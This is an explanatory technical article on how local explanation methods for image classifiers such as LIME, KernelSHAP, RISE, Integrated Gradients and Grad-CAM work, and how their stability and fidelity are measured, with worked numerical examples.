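# Evaluating the Robustness of Local Explanations for Image Classifiers

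## How does a local explanation of an image classifier work?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.90 for "lion", 0.04 for "cheetah", and small numbers for the rest. In most classifiers these numbers are probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest number is the prediction. A local explanation is an account of which parts of one image mattered to one prediction, which the classifier's output doesn't show. It usually gives each pixel or region a score, called its attribution, which software draws over the image as highlighted patches or a heatmap.

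People want such explanations mainly to decide whether to trust a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), gives an example from text. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but the explanation for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. With images, the equivalent would be an explanation that highlights a watermark or a patch of background.

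An explanation is of little use for this purpose if it changes each time someone requests it. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when a user reruns the method, alters one of its settings, or alters the image imperceptibly. The causes of such changes depend on how the method builds the explanation. LIME is a natural starting point because BayLIME and BayesLIME, two Bayesian methods that aim for more reliable explanations, both extend it.

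### LIME step by step

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It runs the classifier on altered copies of one image, then fits a simple formula, called the surrogate, that predicts the outputs from which parts of the image were visible. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default settings of the image version, some of which differ from those in the original LIME paper.

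LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups points around the same density peak. On Garreau and Mardaoui's test images, it produced about 60 superpixels on average. LIME then works only with these regions, which rules out some explanations. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of superpixels can explain because the tone covers the whole image.

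LIME next makes random masks, 1,000 by default. A mask is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per superpixel, where 1 leaves the region as it was and 0 hides it. Each entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With 60 superpixels there are about 10¹⁸ possible masks, so a second run will almost certainly draw a different set.

The classifier needs a complete image, so LIME has to fill the hidden regions. By default it paints each one in its own mean colour, though the user can choose a single colour such as black. The fill colour affects the attributions. Filling a superpixel of plain blue sky with its mean colour barely changes the image, so the classifier's output barely changes either, and the sky's attribution comes out near zero even if the classifier depends on it.

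Each filled-in copy is a perturbed sample. LIME runs the classifier once on every sample (each run is a query) and keeps the output for the class in question.

A copy with nearly everything missing has little to do with the original, so LIME weights the samples by closeness:

w = exp(−D² / 2ν²), with D = 1 − √(k/d)

Here k is the number of visible superpixels out of d, and D is the cosine distance between the sample's mask and the all-ones mask of the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested ordinary Euclidean distance for images. The kernel width ν, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The weight is about 0.87 for a sample that hides a quarter of the superpixels, 0.50 for one that hides half, and 0.14 for one that hides three quarters. Because a coin flip determines whether each superpixel is hidden, nearly every sample hides roughly half of them. With 60 superpixels,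 the great majority of weights therefore lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, and hardly any sample is close to the original image, so LIME's "local" explanation covers a fairly wide neighbourhood.

Then LIME fits the surrogate, a linear formula with one coefficient per superpixel and an intercept. It looks for the coefficients β that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − zᵢᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖²

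The first term is the weighted squared error of the surrogate over the samples. The second is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and keeps the problem solvable when samples are few. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the solution in closed form:

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

The column y holds the n classifier outputs. Z is the matrix of masks, with one row zᵢᵀ per sample and one column per superpixel, plus a column of ones for the intercept. W is a diagonal matrix with the weights w₁ to wₙ, I is the identity matrix, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the raised T marks a transpose. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), which introduced BayesLIME, gives the same formula with λ fixed at 1, LIME's default. Garreau and Mardaoui omit the penalty from their analysis, arguing that it hardly matters with 1,000 samples and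 at most about 100 superpixels. Omitting it would be harder to defend with only 100 samples.

The entries of β̂ are the attributions. A large positive coefficient marks a superpixel whose presence raises the class score, and a negative coefficient marks one whose presence lowers it. The usual display highlights only the superpixels with the five largest positive coefficients.

### A worked example with three superpixels

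Suppose an image has three superpixels, a, b and c, and the classifier's output for the class of interest is

0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1ab

where each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if not. Region c does nothing. Regions a and b each help on their own, and together they add a further 0.1. There are only eight masks, so LIME could query them all. Give them equal weights and leave out the ridge penalty. The outputs are then as follows, each row standing for two masks, one with c and one without.

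| a | b | Classifier | Fitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.875 |

Because every combination occurs equally often, each coefficient is the mean output with the region visible minus the mean output without it. For region a, this is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 − (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. For b, it is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. For c, both means are 0.475, so the coefficient is 0. The best-fitting intercept is 0.075.

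The coefficients of a and b are 0.5 and 0.2 in the classifier's own formula but 0.55 and 0.25 in the surrogate. They differ because the classifier's formula also includes a joint effect, 0.1ab, which a linear surrogate cannot represent exactly. The closest linear approximation to ab over these masks is 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. One tenth of this adds 0.05 to each coefficient and takes 0.025 off the intercept, and the surrogate misses every output by 0.025. Its coefficient for a, 0.55, is therefore halfway between the 0.5 that the output gains when a alone is added to an empty image and the 0.6 that it loses when a alone is removed from the full image.

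The split depends on the weights. With LIME's default weights instead of equal ones, the same calculation gives about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.00, which is closer to the losses from the full image because samples near the full image count for more. The split also depends on where the superpixel boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui studied an artificial classifier that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a given shape is lit. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it spreads over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, so one half for two and one quarter for three. The coefficient drops to about one half even when only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel.

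### Other ways to compute attributions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents KernelSHAP, which keeps LIME's regression but drops the penalty and changes the weights. A sample with k of d regions visible gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d,k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d,k) is the number of masks with k visible regions. The weight is infinite for the full and empty masks, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on those two. If the regression uses every mask, its coefficients equal the Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that region is added, taken over all orders in which the regions could be added. If an effect needs three regions at once, each gets a third of it under this rule, but a quarter under LIME.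 *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects quite differently from LIME's exponential kernel.

Occlusion covers one square patch of the image at a time and measures how far the output falls. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compares this with LIME, which hides random sets of regions. The difference matters when evidence is redundant. If either of two eyes is enough for the classifier to recognise a face, covering one eye at a time doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both eyes a score of zero.

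*RISE* (2018) introduced Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE), which also hides random parts of the image but uses neither superpixels nor a regression. It makes each mask by drawing a random on/off grid at low resolution, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it slightly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, a pixel's attribution is the mean output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a comparison on factory images, used 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid.

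The plain gradient method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. The method's weakness is saturation. When the network already gives the class a high score, small changes to a pixel may barely affect that score, so even an important pixel can get a gradient near zero.

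Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the class score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they are always relative to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each input receives one half if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second input receives everything if the baseline is (1, 0). Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth classifiers, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel. The resemblance weakens as networks grow. They compared the top five superpixels from each method, dividing the number shared by the total number on either list. This overlap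 fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.35 for the large network InceptionV3, where chance would give about 0.05.

Grad-CAM works at a layer inside a convolutional network, usually a late one. Each channel in that layer is a coarse map of where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map and uses the averages as weights to sum the maps. It then keeps the positive part of the sum and enlarges it to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap is therefore blurry, but it takes about as little computation as a plain gradient.

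LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and RISE only query the classifier, whereas gradient methods need access to the network itself. The query-based methods therefore work on a model behind a web interface, or on one with no useful gradient. A random forest, for example, outputs a constant within each small region of input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients would return only zeros.

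The table applies the methods to the three-superpixel example. In the two gradient rows, a, b and c vary continuously, blending each region from its fill colour (0) to its real appearance (1).

| Method | Access | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | Queries | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | Queries | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
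| RISE, without smoothing | Queries | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| Plain gradient at the full image | Gradients | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from the empty image | Gradients | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

RISE gives 0.475 to a region that has no effect because its scores are average outputs rather than changes in output. Only the differences between the scores are meaningful. The regions happen to be in the same order in every row of this simple example, but this doesn't hold in general. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

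### Three ways an explanation can vary

The output of a given explanation method can change for three reasons, one of which is chance. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, ran LIME three times on one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, with 100 samples each time, and got three noticeably different sets of highlighted regions. Run-to-run consistency is agreement between such repeats, where only the random samples differ. RISE has the same problem, as does any KernelSHAP run that samples its masks. Occlusion and the gradient methods above return the same result every time because they use no random sampling.

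Occlusion still requires a choice of patch size, Integrated Gradients a baseline, Grad-CAM a layer, and LIME a kernel width, fill colour and superpixel algorithm. The less an explanation changes when these settings change, the more robust it is to them. The shift from 0.55 to 0.58 in the example was a mild case of such a change.

Input stability concerns whether an explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly. The explanation may change because the classifier responds differently to the new image or because the explanation method processes it differently. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw superpixels by hand, describes the second cause, in which noise changes how the superpixels form and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant.

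Papers use these terms differently. Slack and colleagues call explanations "inconsistent" when repeated runs disagree and "unstable" when small changes to the input alter them, while *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" for both. In practice, adding noise to an image and rerunning LIME with fresh masks measures input stability and run-to-run variation together. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, separates them only if the superpixels stay the same.

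Robustness is separate from fidelity, which is how correctly an explanation describes what the classifier relies on. A program that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly robust in all three senses but would reveal nothing about the classifier. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that suppresses negative signals on the way back through the network, has shown a similar problem. In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey recount, replacing a network's trained weights with random ones left the method's heatmaps looking much the same.

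## What does it mean for an explanation to be stable, and how is it measured?

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when something that shouldn't matter changes. When a method is run repeatedly on the same image and classifier, any difference between the explanations comes from the method. Input stability is harder to justify, because a different image may need a different explanation.

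### Should similar images get similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. First, an explanation can only be valid around a point if it stays roughly constant nearby. Second, people may want to use the explanation to predict what the classifier will do with nearby inputs, and a stable explanation can stand in for the classifier there. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey that covers measures of stability, add that users often assume an explanation also applies to inputs that look the same to them.

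*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy function to show how a gradient can be correct at a point but unstable nearby. The function has two inputs, and its plane is divided into narrow bands. In one band the output rises only with the first input, and in the next only with the second. At the point (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the second input appears irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). Each gradient is right at its own point, but neither describes the neighbourhood. For example, raising the second input from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output to 18, although the first gradient implies no change. The average gradient over a wide area is about (0.5, 0.5), which describes the function better at that scale and hardly changes from point to point.

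Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the classifier isn't. Suppose a classifier relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, and the noise matters more for some images than for others. They think whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the classifier wants to see everything that influenced the output, including the noise. But if the goal is to understand both the classifier and the thing it models, the explanation should show the parts of the image that the classifier uses consistently, so it may have to be more stable than the classifier.

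In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation should vary wherever the classifier's behaviour varies. They trained a small neural network on a two-class toy data set and made slightly altered copies of one point. The network gave every copy the same class as the original, but for some copies its internal activations resembled those of the other class. An explanation that stayed constant across all the copies would have hidden this difference in activations.

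The debugging standard seems better for deciding whether to trust a prediction, because an explanation smoother than the classifier could hide behaviour that should reduce trust. Under that standard, an unstable explanation is a fault only where the classifier itself is stable. Measuring how much the explanation changes is therefore of little use without also measuring how much the classifier's behaviour changes.

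### Measures of input stability

Let e(x) be the list of attributions for image x, let x′ be a slightly changed copy of the image, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list treated as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

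Finding this maximum takes a lot of computation because every candidate x′ needs its own explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a search that picks each new candidate based on earlier results. They allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Any such search can miss the true maximum, and one with fewer evaluations is more likely to.

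The sample-based version uses the same ratio but takes x′ only from the other inputs in a data set that lie within ε of x. It takes little compute and suits data such as yes/no answers, where a tiny change has no meaning. It is less useful for photographs, since two photographs are rarely close pixel by pixel.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare methods. Agarwal and colleagues describe a value close to 1 as the target, but the ratio depends on the units. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 divides every distance between images by 255, so if the explanations stay the same, the ratio becomes 255 times larger.

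Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, leaves out the division:

MaxSens(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

It can never exceed r times the Lipschitz ratio for the same neighbourhood. Its advantage is that it stays finite as long as the attributions do, whereas the Lipschitz ratio may not. In the toy function, two points on either side of a band edge can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by √2, so the ratio has no upper limit. The same can happen with gradient explanations of networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

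Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity from 50 randomly altered copies of each image, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. They first scaled every explanation to length one, so a value of 0 means identical explanations and 2 means exact opposites. Testing 50 copies takes little compute, but it may well miss the change that alters the explanation most, because an image can change in so many directions.

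Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean:

AvgSens(x) = E ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, with x′ drawn at random from the neighbourhood

Subhash and colleagues credit this measure to Bhatt and colleagues. Random sampling estimates it without bias. A few isolated jumps have little effect on it, so it barely reflects a weakness that only an attacker would find.

The three measures can disagree about which change is worst. Suppose a method gives an image the attributions (0.55, 0.25, 0.00) and gives three noisy copies the following attributions.

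| Copy | Distance from image | Attributions | Change | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.52, 0.29, 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.55, 0.22, 0.00 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

For these copies, max-sensitivity is 0.05 and average sensitivity is 0.04. The Lipschitz estimate of 3.0 comes from copy 3, whose explanation changed the least.

None of these formulas takes the classifier's behaviour into account. Agarwal and colleagues propose three that do so to differing degrees, and in all of them a higher value means a less stable explanation. Relative input stability compares the percentage change in the explanation with the percentage change in the image:

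RIS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The divisions inside the norms are elementwise, and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero when the two images are identical. The outer maximum covers only images x′ that the classifier assigns to the same class as x. This condition is loose because the classifier can still label an image "lion" after the probability of that class falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

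Relative representation stability keeps the same numerator but divides it by the percentage change in the network's internal activations, so it requires access to the network. Relative output stability divides by ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ instead, where h(x) is the list of logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If two noisy copies each change the explanation by 20%, but the logits change by 0.01 for one and by 2 for the other, the ratios are 20 and 0.1. The first ratio is high because the explanation changed while the logits barely did, and the second is low because the logits changed substantially too.

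Percentages allow comparison between methods whose attributions have different magnitudes, but they give great weight to trivial regions. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.40 has changed by only 20%. The percentage is also undefined when the original value is zero, whether that value is an attribution or a black pixel. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on three tabular data sets, about credit, bail and income. This problem would be more common with heatmaps, which often contain large areas of zeros.

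### Comparing two maps

All of these formulas subtract one explanation from another, which makes sense only if the two are on the same scale. Many studies instead use a similarity score, which can also compare explanations from different methods.

Top-k overlap is the number of regions that appear among the k highest in both explanations, divided by k. Some papers, including Garreau and Mardaoui's, divide instead by the number of regions that appear on at least one of the two lists. If two top-five lists share four superpixels, the overlap is 4/5 = 0.80 by the first rule and 4/6 = 0.67 by the second. The score suits LIME because LIME usually displays only the top few regions. But it can change abruptly. If the fifth and sixth superpixels have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change can swap them and lower the score by 0.20 under the first rule.

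Pearson correlation uses the attributions themselves. For two maps u and v,

r = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]

where ū and v̄ are the means. The result runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if someone multiplies a map by a positive number or adds a constant to it. One or two very large attributions can dominate it.

Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation on ranks. If there are m regions, no ties, and a difference dᵢ between the two ranks of region i, it simplifies to

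ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, prefer rank correlation (ρ) because people usually see explanations as a short ranked list. They compare the reference scores (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) with two candidates. The first, (0.21, 0.10, 0.32), has the same order as the reference, so ρ is 1. The second, (0.21, 0.30, 0.12), has the reverse order, so ρ is −1. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists, is still about 0.8 for the second candidate because all the scores are positive and the mean isn't subtracted first. Pearson correlation does subtract the mean, and it is almost exactly 1 for the first candidate and −1 for the second.

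They also point out a drawback of rank correlation, which is serious for images. When many features are unimportant, their order is random, but rank correlation still gives that order full weight. For example, if only five of 60 superpixels matter, and two explanations put those five first in the same order but rank the other 55 at random, the expected rank correlation is only about 0.23, while the top-five overlap is 1.

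Comparing attributions also requires deciding whether to count their sign. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rank features by absolute value, so a region whose attribution flips from 0.5 to −0.5 keeps its rank, although its meaning has reversed. Such choices can change which method scores best. On their 20 tabular data sets, LIME came closest to the reference scores by cosine and Euclidean similarity, but local permutation importance, which replaces one feature at a time with values from other examples, came closest by rank correlation.

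The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It compares two maps window by window and averages the results. Within one window,

SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂)]

where μᵤ and μᵥ are the mean attributions in the window, σᵤ² and σᵥ² their variances, σᵤᵥ their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that keep the fraction defined. Identical windows score 1. The other scores would stay the same if someone scrambled the pixels of both maps in the same way, whereas SSIM responds to local patterns. Its weakness is empty space. Where both maps are close to zero, the constants dominate and the window scores close to 1, so two heatmaps with small highlights in different places can still get a high average.

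### Measures for repeated runs and settings

Pairwise scores become unwieldy with many runs. Kendall's W summarises the agreement among any number of rankings in one number between 0 and 1. Let k runs rank m features, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that feature i received, and let R̄ be the mean of those sums. Then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (k²(m³ − m))

If the runs agree, some features get only low ranks and others only high ones, so their rank sums are far apart. The sums are closer together when the runs disagree. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three LIME-style explanations of four features.

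| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The mean rank sum is 7.5. The squared differences from it are 20.25, 2.25, 12.25 and 6.25, which add up to 41. W is therefore 12 × 41 / (9 × 60) = 492/540, or about 0.91.

The average rank correlation between pairs of runs equals (kW − 1)/(k − 1), here about 0.87. For random rankings, the expected correlation is zero, so the expected W is 1/k. That is 0.33 for three runs, but 0.005 for the 200 runs that Zhao and colleagues used. Low values of W are therefore not comparable across different numbers of runs.

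W treats all features equally, and in this example the only disagreement is between features 3 and 4, which hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues supplement it with a dispersion of ranks weighted by importance:

Σᵢ (gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ) · Var(rankᵢ) / Mean(rankᵢ)

gᵢ is the average absolute attribution of feature i after each run's attributions have been scaled to length one. In the example, the first two features always keep their rank, so their dispersion is 0, meaning perfect agreement. The other two have dispersions of about 0.09 and 0.10 but together hold only about 5% of the total importance, so the weighted sum is about 0.005. Without the weights, the average dispersion would be about 0.05.

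One reason Zhao and colleagues introduced this measure was that W can't distinguish explanations with the same ranking but different attributions. The new measure only partly fixes this, because if every run produces the same ranking, every variance is zero and so is the result, however much the attributions change.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how many of the top ranks a user can rely on. They run the explanation method 50 times on the same input and estimate a distribution of scores for each feature. The distance between two features is 1 minus the overlap of their distributions. The overlap is the area the two curves share divided by the total area they cover. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every two are farther apart than a chosen threshold. For two bell curves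 with the same standard deviation, the distance is about 0.55 when their means are one standard deviation apart and about 0.81 when they are two apart.

This is closer to what a LIME user needs to know, since it could show that the top two superpixels are reliable and the next three are interchangeable. Conti and colleagues tested it only on tabular data, but it would carry over to superpixels, which stay the same from run to run if the user fixes the segmentation. A low k does not necessarily mean the method is flawed. If the classifier relies equally on two regions, even an accurate method will rank them in a random order, which lowers both k and W.

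For robustness to settings, Zhao and colleagues measure how much the attributions change per unit of kernel width:

R = median of ‖e(ν₁) − e(ν₂)‖ / |ν₁ − ν₂|

where e(ν) is the explanation of the same image with kernel width ν, and ν₁ and ν₂ come at random from a range of plausible widths. In the three-superpixel example from the previous section, doubling the width from 0.25 to 0.50 changes the attributions from about (0.577, 0.277, 0.001) to (0.562, 0.262, 0.005). The distance between these is 0.021, and dividing by 0.25 gives a change of about 0.08 per unit of width. Zhao and colleagues computed such ratios for 5,000 pairs of widths. They took the median because the maximum is hard to find and extreme values would distort a mean. The result depends on the range, which the user has to choose by trial.

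### Three traps

A constant explanation gets a perfect stability score. Yeh and colleagues note that any constant explanation has the lowest possible max-sensitivity, so the program from the previous section that highlights the centre of every image would too. A fixed list of distinct scores would also get a Lipschitz estimate of 0, a Kendall's W of 1 and a change of 0 per unit of kernel width. Less extreme ways of reducing the changes between explanations are harder to notice. Averaging every explanation with the same fixed map halves the changes, and multiplying every attribution by 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. Scaling the explanations to length one removes the effect of the multiplication but not of the averaging.

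Agarwal et al. and Conti et al. both include randomly assigned attributions as a control, which shows what an unstable method looks like. A fixed map would be equally useful as an example of a perfectly stable one. Neither control can show whether a stable explanation is correct, so a stability score needs a fidelity score beside it. Yeh et al. used both when they smoothed explanations by averaging them over noisy copies of the image, and they counted lower sensitivity as an improvement only if fidelity didn't get worse.

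**Run-to-run noise can look like input instability.** Suppose two LIME runs on the same image typically differ by 0.03. In the earlier table, the explanation of copy 3 also moved by 0.03, so it may not have responded to the change in the image at all. Dividing by the distance of 0.01 still gives a ratio of 3.0, and at a distance of 0.001 the same noise would give 30. Taking the maximum over many copies inflates the result further, because it favors the runs with the most noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no step that separates this noise from the effect of the input, so some of the instability they report for LIME may come from its random samples.

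One remedy is to fix the random seed, but this tests only one set of masks, so it is worth repeating with several seeds. Another is to average the attributions over many runs before comparing them. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 100 runs would reduce 0.03 to 0.003 but require 100 times as many queries. Kernel width raises the same problem, since comparing two nearly equal widths also means dividing by a tiny number. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 perturbed samples per explanation to limit the noise, and they used the median, which gives further protection.

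Noise can change how an image is divided into superpixels. The seventh attribution in one explanation may then belong to a different part of the image than the seventh in the next, which makes subtracting the two lists meaningless. The comparison has to be made pixel by pixel, with each pixel taking the value of the superpixel that contains it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola blame superpixels for LIME's particular sensitivity to small changes in images of handwritten digits.

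Measured stability also depends on the method for converting superpixel attributions to pixel values. Suppose a superpixel of 200 pixels has an attribution of 0.6, and in the noisy copy it splits into two halves of 100 pixels with 0.3 each. If every pixel receives its superpixel's full attribution, the pixel values drop from 0.6 to 0.3, although the classifier relies on the region as much as before. This method is closer to what a user sees on the screen. Dividing each superpixel's attribution among its pixels is closer to what the classifier does, since every pixel gets 0.003 both times and the map doesn't change. Reusing the original image's superpixels for the noisy copy avoids the choice, but it leaves out the instability from changes in segmentation, which LIME users will encounter in practice.

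## How can one tell whether an explanation describes the classifier correctly?

Nobody knows the true reasons for a deep network's prediction, so an explanation can't be checked against them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew what was important to the model, they wouldn't need to estimate it. The network's weights can be inspected, but there are millions of them, and there is no agreed method for calculating from them how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction.

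Most tests of fidelity use the classifier's own behaviour, or a classifier whose reasons the tester already knows, because people may be wrong about how a classifier works. A tester could check, for example, whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box that someone drew around the object, but this measures agreement with people. *RISE* gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but it would be marked wrong for falling outside the box.

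### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation is right, hiding the regions it ranks highest should quickly lower the class probability. *RISE* turned this idea into two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the full image and sets pixels to a constant value in batches, from the highest attribution to the lowest. After each batch the tester runs the classifier and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve (AUC), and lower is better. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher AUC is better.

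The three-superpixel image from the first section has the output 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1ab. The output starts at 0.9, and deleting a, then b, then c changes it to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages of neighbouring outputs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If each region is a third of the image, each average covers a third of the horizontal axis, so the area under the deletion curve is 0.9/3 = 0.30.

| Ranking | Deletion outputs | Deletion AUC | Insertion outputs | Insertion AUC |
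|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |
| b, a, c | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| c, b, a | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.30 |

Both scores depend only on the order of the regions. All six methods in the first section's comparison ranked a above b above c, so they would all get 0.30 and 0.67, even though their attributions for b ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, also depends on the sizes of the attributions. To compute it, one alters the image at random, uses the attributions to predict how much the output will fall, and averages the squared error over many alterations. For example, LIME's attribution for a is 0.55, so the predicted fall from hiding a is 0.55. The actual fall is 0.60, so the squared error is 0.0025.

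The tester also has to choose what replaces a deleted pixel. *RISE* uses a blurred canvas for insertion because pixels added to a plain canvas create sharp edges, and the classifier might classify an oval patch as a balloon. For deletion it uses a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, LIME scored 0.122 for deletion and 0.694 for insertion. RISE did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727, but it used 8,000 masks per image while LIME used 1,000 samples, so part of RISE's lead may come from the extra queries. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) also found RISE ahead of LIME on ImageNet, but with insertion scores of 0.50 for RISE and 0.34 for LIME, so the absolute numbers mean little outside one experimental set-up.

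Insertion and deletion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion suits spread-out maps because they add more secondary evidence early on, and that this explains RISE's good results. It argues that deletion is preferable because the first and most important steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it. The argument is reasonable, but the paper also proposes an explanation method that does best on deletion.

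### Images with missing regions are unlike the training data

Ordinary training photographs rarely have patches blanked out in grey or black, so when a classifier's score drops on an image with such patches, the cause may be the lost evidence or the image's strange appearance. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with a constant, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network couldn't use it.

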